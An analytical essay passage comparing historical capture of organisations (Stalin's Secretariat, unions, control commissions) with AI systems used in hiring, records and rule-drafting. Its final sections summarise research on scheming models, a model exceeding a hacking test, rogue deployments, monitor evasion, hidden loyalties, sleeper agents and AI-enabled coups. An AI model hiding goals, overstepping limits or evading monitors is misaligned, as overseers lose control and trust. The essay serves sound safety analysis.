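Hua's defeat is only partly a failure of administrative control, though, because his titles didn't include the day-to-day work of choosing officials. In December 1977 Hu Yaobang, an ally of Deng, took over the party's Organization Department, the Chinese counterpart of the Secretariat's personnel office. He reinstated large numbers of officials who had lost their posts under Mao and had good reason to support Deng, so part of Deng's victory came through appointments. The order of events still supports Torigian's emphasis on prestige, because the officers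 were applauding Deng and mocking the center four months before Hu took the job.

Torigian argues that Malenkov and Hua were more willing to share power than the men who beat them. His evidence comes from four contests in two countries, all soon after the death of a dominant leader, when old soldiers and revolutionaries still had great prestige. Contests among officials without that prestige, such as those of the 1980s, may depend more on the offices the rivals hold.

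### How dictators fall

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a regular procedure. He could establish how 303 of them lost power. Insiders removed 205 of those 303, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

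Svolik calls all 205 removals by insiders coups, including Khrushchev's. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *How Dictatorships Work*, use the word only for removals by members of the regime's own military. The 68 percent figure therefore combines removals by military force with removals by a majority of colleagues, so it can't be used to estimate how often officials win by administrative means. It also excludes leaders who died in office, such as Stalin and Brezhnev. It does show that a leader who controls the masses is in danger if he loses his colleagues' support.

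Svolik argues that colleagues often fail to stop a leader who is gathering power because their only real threat is to remove him. Dictatorships have no independent authority that could force a leader to keep his promises. Plotters who fail may be killed, so colleagues may let a small grab for power pass. Each grab that succeeds makes him harder to stop, until he is safe. Svolik concludes that careers like Stalin's should be rare but occur in all kinds of dictatorship.

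Suppose a leader needs five successful power grabs and faces a one-in-three chance of removal each time. His chance of surviving all five is (2/3)⁵, or about 13 percent, so about 87 of every 100 leaders who try would be removed before they finish.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz also found that leaders gain more personal power when the group that brought them to office is divided, because they can bargain with each faction separately and give up less in return for support. This fits Stalin, who sided with Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky, then with Bukharin against Kamenev and Zinoviev.

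### How dictators take over appointments

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) also built a dataset of 4,587 country-years of autocracy between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, used its later version, which has eight yes-or-no measures of personal control, to trace the steps that 466 dictators took. Four of the measures concern the government and the party:

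- whether getting an office depends on loyalty to the leader;
- whether he created a new party after taking power;
- whether he controls appointments to the party's executive committee;
- whether that committee is missing or merely approves his decisions.

The other four cover the army and the security forces.

On the civilian side, dictators most often began by making loyalty a condition of office. For 166 of them it was the only first step, and 83 percent of those took it in their first year. Only 13 began by taking control of appointments to the party executive, after 5.4 years on average. Stalin followed roughly the usual order, because his office was placing provincial secretaries years before he could fill the Politburo with his supporters.

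Dictators who started with loyalty appointments to civilian posts ruled for 12.6 years on average, compared with 8.8 years for the whole sample. The appointments may have protected them, but leaders who are removed by colleagues within months have little time to take steps like these. The sample includes 93 dictators who never took any. Excluding the two who ruled longest, they lasted 2.7 years on average.

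Brezhnev ruled for 18 years, the longest of the 93. His place in this group is odd, because he brought old colleagues from Dnepropetrovsk in Ukraine into leading positions. The measures seem to miss patronage that stays within normal procedure, the kind that administrative capture relies on. They also start only when a dictator takes power, so they don't show how many officials tried to rise through an appointments office and failed.

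### The secretaries who did not become Stalin

Famous successes make the method look more reliable than it is. People study Stalin's Secretariat because of what he became, while officials who held similar posts and rose no further are mostly forgotten. Blumer made this complaint about Selznick's book on communist tactics, and it applies equally to Lewis's control of the mine workers' union.

A better test starts with everyone who held the office. By a count of Archontology's list, 73 people served as full secretaries of the Central Committee between its first election of a secretary in March 1919 and Gorbachev's election as leader in March 1985. Six of them, about 8 percent, led the party, and those six were all of its leaders after Lenin. Someone who studies only the leaders will therefore see that every one had been a secretary but miss the 67 secretaries who never led the party.

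The 8 percent is also a harsh measure, because only one person can lead at a time and many of the 73 were not trying to. Nikolai Krestinsky is a closer comparison to Stalin. From 1919 to 1921 he sat on the Politburo, the Orgburo and the Secretariat, as Stalin later did. In the winter of 1920–21 he and his fellow secretaries, Preobrazhensky and Serebriakov, supported Trotsky against Lenin in a dispute over the trade unions. Lenin's side won a majority of the delegates, and in March 1921 the Central Committee replaced all three secretaries.

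Krestinsky held the office while Lenin was healthy and opposed to him. Stalin took office with Lenin's support, and seven weeks later Lenin had his first stroke. This suggests that control of appointments works best when the person above the administrator is absent or needs him, though two cases aren't enough to prove it.

### Unions that stayed open

Michels had argued that every large organization ends up under a few leaders. In *Union Democracy* (1956), the sociologists Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an exception, the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in North America. Its members elected the national officers directly, two lasting parties competed for the posts, and incumbents regularly lost.

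The researchers combined the union's history with a survey of several hundred members in New York. They found several conditions that kept opposition alive:

1. Printers often worked nights and spent their free time together, so they had clubs and friendships that the union's officers did not control.
2. Large local unions had their own elected leaders, who could support a challenger for national office.
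3. Officers earned little more than skilled printers. A defeated president could go back to the trade without ruin, and so had less reason to cling to his post.
4. Union rules protected printers' jobs, so the leadership could not easily punish its critics at work.

The second condition is the one Lewis removed when he replaced elected district officers with his own.

Lipset and colleagues chose the printers because their union was unusual, so the study has its own selection problem. A study of one union can't show which conditions were necessary. Most of the conditions also came from the nature of the printing trade, so another organization can't simply adopt them.

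*Left Out* (2003), by Judith Stepan-Norris and Maurice Zeitlin, compares the member unions of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, the American federation that organized factory workers in the 1930s and 1940s. It rates the unions' constitutions by how well they protected members' rights and limited leaders' powers, and finds that Communist-led unions were more often democratic than their rivals. It argues that this was because Communists tended to win leadership in unions that workers had built from below, where several factions had to compete for members' support. By contrast, the federation had set up the steelworkers' union from above, under appointed officials and the leadership of Philip Murray, Lewis's former deputy.

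This result is surprising because Selznick treated Communists in unions mainly as a danger to the unions. But the evidence for it is largely the unions' constitutions, and the Bolshevik Rules of 1919 also looked democratic. The Communist leaders of the British electricians' union rigged a ballot. The American evidence better supports the claim that a disciplined faction can lead an organization without closing it to opponents, provided that the opponents keep an organization of their own. In 1949 and 1950 the federation expelled eleven unions as Communist-dominated, a decision the unions' own members did not make.

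### Courts, turnout and the freedom to leave

An outside court can protect members because the captor did not appoint the judges, and members of a union or a company can usually go to one. Courts are slow, though, as the mine workers found. The Soviet Union and Mao's China had no such court, so a contender had to hope that the army or the police would take his side.

High turnout helps prevent a takeover only if the extra voters are independent of the person seeking control. The Sierra Club's record vote came from ordinary members, who did not depend on the candidates for jobs. In 1957 the decision on whether to remove Khrushchev also went to a larger body, the Central Committee, but it was full of officials who depended on the Secretariat he headed, and they kept him in power.

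Members' freedom to leave limits what anyone can gain by capturing an organization, because they can take their money and work with them, but it can also make the capture more secure. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the members who care most about quality may be the first to leave, which deprives the organization of its most active critics. When many moderate churches left the Southern Baptists, their members could worship and teach as they wished, but the conservatives faced fewer opponents at the next annual meeting.

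Leaving the Bolshevik party meant giving up political life. Torigian notes that losers in communist parties rarely fight on from outside, and he quotes a Soviet leader who said there could be "no life for him" outside the party. A defeated Bolshevik usually confessed his errors and asked for readmission.

### The commissions that were supposed to check the party

The Bolsheviks tried to separate the people who checked officials from the people who appointed them. At Lenin's suggestion, the party set up a Central Control Commission in the early 1920s, with local commissions below it, to investigate corruption, abuse of office and breaches of discipline. Nobody could sit on a party committee and a control commission at the same time, and in principle the central commission could investigate members of the Central Committee.

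According to Getty's *Pragmatists and Puritans* (1997), Stalin's faction soon controlled the central commission. Kuibyshev, who had been a secretary under Stalin until April 1923, became one of its leaders. The commission treated opposition to the leadership as a breach of discipline. It met jointly with the Central Committee thirteen times in the 1920s, and Stalin's supporters used the commission's votes to add to their majority.

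The local commissions came under the control of a different group, the local party committees. Local parties elected the commissions' members, but in practice the committees chose them. By the late 1920s the commissions were carrying out tasks for the committees they were supposed to police, and a local secretary could use them to steer a purge away from his friends and towards his opponents.

The commissions still helped some individuals. In the Western Region, around Smolensk, the regional commission readmitted 55 percent of the members whom local parties had expelled in 1931. Readmitting ordinary members evidently did not threaten the regional secretary, but investigating him would have.

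In 1934 Stalin replaced the system with a Party Control Commission, whose regional agents came from Moscow and answered only to Moscow. The agent in Smolensk, Leonid Paparde, saw class enemies everywhere. The regional secretary, Ivan Rumiantsev, needed to bring in the flax harvest and would use any capable person. Elsewhere, the commission's staff investigated a state farm director who had sold 450 pigs without permission, and found that the district party committee, the district soviet and the prosecutor had all received pigs from the farm.

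Getty judges that the new commission had failed by 1938, even though the terror had destroyed many of the local leaders the commission fought. Its agents were independent of the people they inspected, but they owed their posts to Stalin's office, so they could not check the center. Ordinary members had no say in choosing them.

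## AI systems in hiring, record-keeping and rule-drafting

Software now does some of the office work that gave Stalin's staff their influence. An embedded AI system, meaning one that does such work inside an organization, advises if somebody reads its output and then chooses, but decides if its output takes effect before anybody looks at the case. In practice, whether it advises or decides depends on workload, as it did for Aghion and Tirole's busy superior. A recruiter may have the final word on 300 applications, but if she opens only the 20 that the software ranks highest, the software has rejected the other 280.

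### How many employers use AI to choose staff

For *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026), SHRM, an American association of personnel managers, surveyed 1,908 such managers in December 2025. It found that 46 percent of organizations expect to use AI in personnel work in 2026. Recruiting was the most common use, at 27 percent of organizations, and SHRM lists the usual tasks as writing job postings, matching résumés to them and scheduling interviews.

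Surveys of individual managers give higher figures. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports that nearly 80 percent use AI somewhere in recruiting. But only 19 percent say AI screens out some candidates under rules that people set, and only 6 percent say it can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. By these figures, AI mostly advises. The managers were describing their own oversight, however, and someone who skims a ranked list may well count that as a review. The survey comes from Resume Genius, which helps job seekers write résumés and gains if they worry about screening software.

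Employers also use software to manage existing workers. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 firms in six countries about tools that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, and published the results in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). About 90 percent of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 40 percent of the Japanese firms. Many of these tools only track hours or sales, so the figures overstate the use of AI.

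One supplier can influence hiring at many employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan write in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) that virtually all of the 500 largest American companies use screening software from Workday. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling did not decide whether the claims are true.

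Gao and colleagues also tested 14 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for racial bias, using 24,024 pairs of applications for each model. Older and newer models were biased in opposite directions. An employer that updates its software could therefore start to favor a different group of applicants without anyone in the company deciding to.

### Do AI screeners favor AI writing?

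Many applicants now write with the same kinds of model that employers use to screen them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models prefer their own writing. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use, removed the summary from each and had each model write a new one from the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, or between its own and another model's. To separate bias from quality, the researchers controlled for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, and had 18 people judge a sample of the pairs.

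In the researchers' regression, the main models' bias against human writing ranged from 67 to 82 percent. This is the gap between a model's probability of picking its own summary and its probability of picking an equally good human one, so a bias of 82 percent means it picks its own about 91 percent of the time and the human one about 9 percent. In simulated hiring across 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the evaluators saw only two short summaries, with a median of about 50 words for the human ones, while a real screener would also see applicants' jobs and degrees.

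*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference for AI-written text outside hiring. Models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same products, scientific papers and films, and saw each pair in both orders. The first version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), compared the models' choices with those of research assistants who did not know which descriptions were AI-written. The assistants mostly preferred the human product descriptions, but they chose GPT-4's paper abstracts 60 percent of the time, so those abstracts may simply have been better.

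It is less clear that a model recognizes its own work. *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025), a letter about the study, pointed out that the texts carried no labels, so the models might not have been responding to AI authorship as such. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) then recomputed the results from 21,828 individual choices. All five models picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, while human judges picked them 36 percent of the time. But the models favored their own text over other models' by only 1.9 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance, and the true figure is unlikely to be much above 4.

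So the models favor AI prose in general, with little or no extra preference for their own. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he acknowledges that the question bears on its business. His result fits the hiring experiment, where the bias against human writing was strong but the preferences between models were mixed. For example, DeepSeek-V3 strongly favored its own summaries over Llama 3.3's, while GPT-4o showed no consistent preference for its own over those of other models.

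These studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, repeated the test on newer ones, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs, and nine of the models scored them from 1 to 10. When evaluators saw only the letter, letters by the best-liked model gained 0.45 points on average and those by the least-liked lost 0.53. When they also saw the CV, the largest average gain fell to 0.12. The strongest preference any model showed for its own letters was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost none.

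Small score differences still changed who made the shortlist. In the worst case, the 25 stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a laptop for free, and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About two strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because the groups used different models. About two more would have lost theirs anyway, because the two groups' scores overlap.

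Pagan and colleagues did not test letters written by people, so their results don't show whether the large bias against human writing persists in newer models. They traced most of the effect to measurable features of style that employers can check, above all how closely a letter matched the wording of the job advertisement. Xu and colleagues also cut the bias against human writing by 17 to 63 percent, either by telling the model to ignore who wrote the text or by combining the votes of several models.

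None of this gives an AI system a loyal following. Stalin's provincial secretaries knew which office had appointed them and which could remove them. An applicant hired because a model scored her writing highly usually doesn't know this, and has no reason to help the model in return.

### Selecting people who trust AI

A screener could still change an organization by changing the kind of people it hires. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the opening paragraph of 566 résumés to create versions in which the same candidate trusted AI, was skeptical of it, used it pragmatically or did not mention it. The skeptical version was polite and professional, and it stressed checking AI output and leaving decisions to people.

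All seven models the researchers tested preferred the trusting version of a candidate to the skeptical one. The margin, wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons, ranged from 42 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku to 81 for GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Flash preferred pragmatic candidates to trusting ones, so enthusiasm by itself did not always help. The penalty for caution was more consistent. Differences in qualifications limited the effect when the researchers compared different people instead of versions of the same person.

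Mao and colleagues simulated company boards whose members all had the same attitude to AI. The boards voted on 154 proposals, some sound and some with a fatal flaw, such as a breach of regulations or figures that did not add up.

| Board members' attitude to AI | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 97.5% | 86.5% |
| Pragmatic | 100% | 77.0% |
| No stated attitude | 97.5% | 51.4% |
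| Skeptical | 97.5% | 14.9% |

Trusting boards approved flawed proposals 28 points more often when the proposals would hand executive decisions to AI than when they concerned ordinary operations. If real boards behaved this way, AI screening would favor people who then give AI more to do.

The evidence for that last step is weak. The directors were copies of GPT-4o instructed to hold a given attitude, so the table shows how one model plays these parts. The hiring half of the experiment is stronger because it used real résumés and tested a task that employers give to such models. It also resembles how the Secretariat may have favored people who followed the line.

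*BiasLab* (2026), a project that measures language models' preferences on workplace questions, found that the models uniformly favored AI-assisted hiring. It therefore advises organizations not to rely on a model's assessment when deciding whether to use AI in hiring. Local Bolshevik parties had a similar problem when they objected to a nominee from Moscow, because their appeal went to the office that had nominated him.

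### Files, transcripts and summaries

Hiring software also creates records. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on recruitment systems, describes tools that fill in sparse résumés and warns that they may turn a model's plausible guess into false biographical evidence. Models can also extract facts from a résumé in the right format but get them wrong, and readers have little reason to check a tidy record against the original.

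*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke and colleagues, 2024) found that about 1 percent of the transcripts that OpenAI's speech-recognition system produced contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on interviews with social workers who use AI to write up their meetings. Many valued the time it saved, but one said the software had recorded suicidal thoughts that the client had never mentioned. The social workers differed widely in how long they spent checking the drafts.

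Summaries can mislead even if they contain no invented facts. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the case notes of 617 people receiving social care in England and made copies that differed only in the person's gender. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often when summarizing the male versions. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. An official deciding who needs care could therefore read a different description of the same person depending on which model the council used.

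Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, found that AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to state a result too broadly. Asking the models to be accurate usually made this worse. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but a manager who reads only summaries can't tell how often they are wrong.

### Drafting and reviewing rules

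In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT draft a bill to stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. The council adopted it unanimously, and he revealed its origin only after it had become law. The councillors made the decision, since they could have amended or rejected the text, but they didn't know that they might want to read it more carefully than usual.

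In July 2025 The Washington Post reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team in the Trump administration, had built an AI tool to identify which of about 200,000 federal regulations the law no longer required. According to an internal presentation, the housing department had used it to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its rules in under two weeks. One employee said the tool had wrongly flagged some rules as going beyond the law.

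In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft new regulations with Google's Gemini. A presenter had told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing, and the department's chief lawyer said he wanted rules that were "good enough". Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and have an official approve the final text, so formally the AI system only advises.

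Faster drafting could weaken these checks even if they all stay in place. If a department writes ten drafts in the time one used to take, but has the same number of lawyers to read them, each draft gets a tenth of the attention. But AI also lets critics write competing drafts just as quickly, which could weaken the position of Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter if the rules allow critics to submit them.

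### A minister and a company director

In September 2025 Albania gave the title of minister to Diella, a chatbot meant to fight corruption in public procurement. The National Agency for the Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Prime Minister Edi Rama promised it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders. But the presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a person legally holds the powers.

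A year later, prosecutors were investigating the agency that built Diella over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegations concern the agency's conduct, but they still undermine the reason for the appointment, since a minister that can't take bribes offers little protection if the people who maintain it can. In a speech to the United Nations that month, Rama called Diella an AI "instrument" that Albania had created to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). This description was more modest than his original promise. It is unclear how many tenders, if any, the software has decided.

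Rama also announced in October 2025 that each of his party's 83 members of parliament would get an AI assistant derived from Diella. It would record sessions, summarize what members had missed and suggest whom to answer. If the plan goes ahead, these members will get their account of debates from a system the government controls. Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asks who is in charge in Albania when algorithms shape decisions. With these assistants, it would most likely be whoever writes their instructions.

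Kazakhstan went further on paper in October 2025, when its state holding company, Samruk-Kazyna, gave a voting seat on its board to SKAI, an AI system trained on the fund's internal documents. Smolina (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* that the fund has assets of $96 billion and that its revenue equaled 14 percent of national output in 2021.

One vote does not give SKAI much power. The prime minister chairs the board, and the government helps set the investment priorities of the companies the fund owns. SKAI was also a co-opted director by Coles and colleagues' measure, because it joined the board while Nurlan Zhakupov was chief executive. In November 2026 the authorities detained Zhakupov on suspicion of a corruption-related offense. On 1 December President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev called the fund "a center of corporate bureaucracy", appointed a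 new chief executive and ordered another overhaul, with proposals due within a month.

### The maker's influence over its model

The company that makes an AI model can change how the model behaves for everyone who uses it. In September 2026 an American appeals court accepted this as a reason to treat a supplier as a security risk. The dispute began when Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

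The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

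The Pentagon's argument would apply to any organization that lets an outside company's model handle its staffing, files or rules. It doesn't address whether a model might act on its own, although in researchers' tests AI agents have acted against their simulated employers. The retaliation ruling suggests a danger on the other side, that a government can use a security label to punish a supplier for objecting to how the government uses its product.

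### Keeping responsibility traceable

AI could also make an organization harder to capture if it leaves a clear record of who decided what. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) start from Weber's view of bureaucracy as a system in which orders and responsibility follow a known chain. Officials can hold responsibility because they care about losing their rank, income or freedom, but an AI system can't because its operator can delete its memory or switch off its response to any penalty.

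If people treat the system as responsible anyway, the result is what Schmitz and Bryson call an "ethics sink", an arrangement in which responsibility disappears. They argue that such arrangements come from choices about design and procurement, so organizations can avoid them. They set three conditions for using AI in a bureaucracy:

1. Clear and fair lines of accountability lead to human beings.
2. The people whose work the system supports can verify that it works correctly.
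3. The system does not weaken the bureaucracy's ability to carry out the law faithfully or to provide long-term stability.

Schmitz and Bryson argue that officials don't need a full explanation of how a large model reaches its output, in reply to the common objection that nobody can give one. Managers already supervise people without knowing what goes on in their heads. If a system marks the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read both and see whether it is right.

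This reply works well for the example, but less well for screening. Checking 280 rejected applications takes about as long as screening them without software, and the mistake isn't visible when a strong candidate never reaches an interview. An employer would need people to read a random sample of the rejections, which costs money and finds only some of the errors.

Schmitz and Bryson themselves point to several dangers. People tend to trust automated output too readily, and an official nominally in charge may be blamed for a system he could not really control. Discretion can move from many front-line officials to a few designers and analysts. This can make capture easier, because officials with different views may question an order or report wrongdoing, and replacing their judgment with identical software leaves fewer people who might do so. A provider can also blackmail a government that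 depends on it alone.

Their case for transparency rests on reasoning about institutions, not on measurements of offices that have adopted AI. It also depends on who can read the records. Stalin's Secretariat kept detailed files and followed up closely on its decisions, but it controlled who saw the files. A complete log of an AI system's work would help members, shareholders or a court only if they could get it without asking the office that runs the system.

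## Could an AI system take power from inside an organization?

Someone who fears that AI could take over an organization from inside may mean any of three things:

1. An AI system has aims that nobody intended and gains power through its own administrative work.
2. A person gains power with the help of AI staff that obey only him.
3. Nobody plots anything, but institutions stop answering to people once AI does the work for which they used to need people's consent.

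Each claim needs its own evidence, and a remedy for one danger can make another worse. Perfectly obedient AI staff, for example, would remove the danger of disobedient AI but would also be an ideal tool for an ambitious president or chief executive.

### An AI system with its own aims

AI companies are the likeliest place for this to happen first, because their most capable models usually work inside the company before anyone outside can use them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, worry about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

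1. Training leaves a model with an unintended goal, and the model hides it.
2. The company gives the model work that comes with access to code, data and computers, including work on the next generation of models.
3. The model uses this access to get more, and each request looks like part of its job.
4. When somebody notices, the company can no longer remove the model or no longer wants to.

An AI system comes closest to having appointment power when it works on its successor. A model that prepares the successor's training data and runs the successor's tests can influence what will do its job next. If the successor inherits the model's goal and is given the same work, it can pass the goal on in turn. This is a circular flow of power, but without the delegates whom a party leader's appointees select to keep the leader in office.

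AI models have overstepped their authority in tests. The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the test version of the model lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its public models. These runs are evidence only of a model overstepping limits during a task, which is different from gathering power for later use.

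METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has looked for something closer to a takeover. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning AI agents running without the company's knowledge or permission. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a summary of METR's work at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, adds that the agents could not have made such a deployment very robust, and that METR left out indirect ways of undermining human control. This is a large gap here, because an AI system that gained influence through hiring, summaries and drafts would be doing it indirectly.

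Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it listed being wrong about this among the report's limitations. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

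The reason for the verdict matters because safeguards that worked on one model might work on the next, but a lack of ability no longer protects anyone once the models improve. METR's June report found that agents could already recreate complex programs that would take people weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with much more access to internal data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

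Better tests might settle the question, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no established methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. For now, the claim that an AI system could take power from inside an organization rests on a coherent argument and some evidence that models exceed their instructions. There is almost no evidence about AI systems taking power through appointments, records and procedure.

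### What an AI administrator has that a human lacks

According to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought on how a few people could use AI to seize power, AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a very advanced system by 2030. Each copy could work around the clock and do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. Stalin's assignment department could barely keep up with its caseload, but an AI system would not have that bottleneck.

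A human faction has to meet, write letters and trust its members. The Bolsheviks' ban on factions worked because such organizing leaves traces. Copies of one model tend to treat similar cases alike without communicating. An employer that screens applicants with a thousand copies could therefore get a consistent slant in its hiring with no conspiracy to discover. But the same uniformity makes a slant easier to find, since testing one copy is a fair test of the rest, whereas questioning one provincial secretary would not have revealed the views of the others.

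An AI system with access to an organization's personnel files, mail and minutes could also read all of them. In Harris's account, the Secretariat's staff knew too little about the people they posted to sort them by loyalty. The AI system would not have that problem, and neither would the person directing it. A simple defence is to withhold the files. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set tiers of access to their internal systems according to need, and that a dedicated board and a technical team enforce the rules. Who appoints the board would matter a great deal, as it did for the Bolshevik control commissions.

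Finally, AI staff need no patronage. Stalin's officials expected salaries, rations and security in their posts, and a rival could in principle offer them a better deal. Copies of a model don't need promotions or income. A human leader with AI staff is therefore more independent than Stalin was, but an AI system acting on its own account gains little, because it would still need people to do things for it.

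### Legal office, retraining, logs and followers

An AI system holds no legal office. It can't sign as a company's legal representative or appear as one in the official register, which helped Arm China's dismissed chief executive hold out. It also has no vote, outside a few experiments such as the Kazakh state fund's. But Stalin's title carried little formal authority in 1922, and the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model in effect decides most questions without any right to do so. An AI system without an office could still shape decisions that nobody questions. The lack of an office would matter in an open dispute, because staff have a duty to obey their manager and none to obey the software.

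Retraining is a stronger defence. A developer can change how a model behaves, whereas the Central Committee could have dismissed Stalin but could not have changed his character. A customer can also switch to another model. The defence depends on somebody noticing a reason to act and having a substitute without the same fault. An office that has let go of everyone who knew the work can't easily do without its software, and the replacement may be the same company's next model, which the old one may have helped to train. Retraining is also a power worth capturing, because whoever controls it can change how a whole staff of AI systems behaves at once.

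Monitoring logs might reveal what managers miss. According to URIBurner's summary of METR's assessment, monitors caught more than 80 percent of the cases in artificial scenarios. A slow campaign of many small steps would very likely fail if a monitor caught each forbidden act with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, since the chance of five in a row escaping would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But the misses are probably not independent, because a method that escapes notice once may escape it again. Ranking one good candidate above another would also look ordinary in the logs. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

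Someone who doesn't depend on the office that keeps the logs also needs to read them. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although it made no redactions. In the November review, it could only redact non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether they affected the findings.

The hardest objection to answer is that an AI system cannot offer followers a career. Khrushchev's supporters in 1957 had their own reasons to want him in office, and an AI system has no equivalent supporters. It could make itself useful, though, and Harris's explanation of Stalin's support suggests how it might find defenders without winning anyone's loyalty. If provincial secretaries backed Stalin because his opponents threatened their jobs, officials might resist removing an AI system if going back to the old methods threatened theirs. But they would be protecting themselves,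 and would probably drop the system for a rival product that protected them equally well.

### A leader with loyal AI staff

A person who already runs an organization has the legal office and the followers that an AI system lacks. Forethought's argument about such people goes as follows:

1. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order.
2. Advanced AI systems can do the work of these people.
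3. A leader gets the systems to put his orders first, either openly or through a hidden loyalty.
4. He can then do what his human staff would have refused to do.

Forethought adds that the danger grows if only a few people have access to the most capable systems, because those people could use them to plan, persuade and hack on a scale nobody else could match.

Some of the routes Forethought describes are ordinary coups with robots in place of soldiers. Its example from civilian government is much closer to administrative capture. A popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch, put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the president replaces the remaining staff and the courts allow it, while the offices and laws formally remain in place.

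Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default. It thinks there will be pressure to make them follow the law, especially in government and the military. That pressure may fail if instructions are vague, for example if an army buys a system that must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first. A hidden loyalty would be harder to catch. The head of an AI company could have his current models build it into the next ones, which ministries and armies might later use. Researchers have shown in the laboratory that the basic idea works by building "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Getting such a model through years of tests by hostile experts would be much harder.

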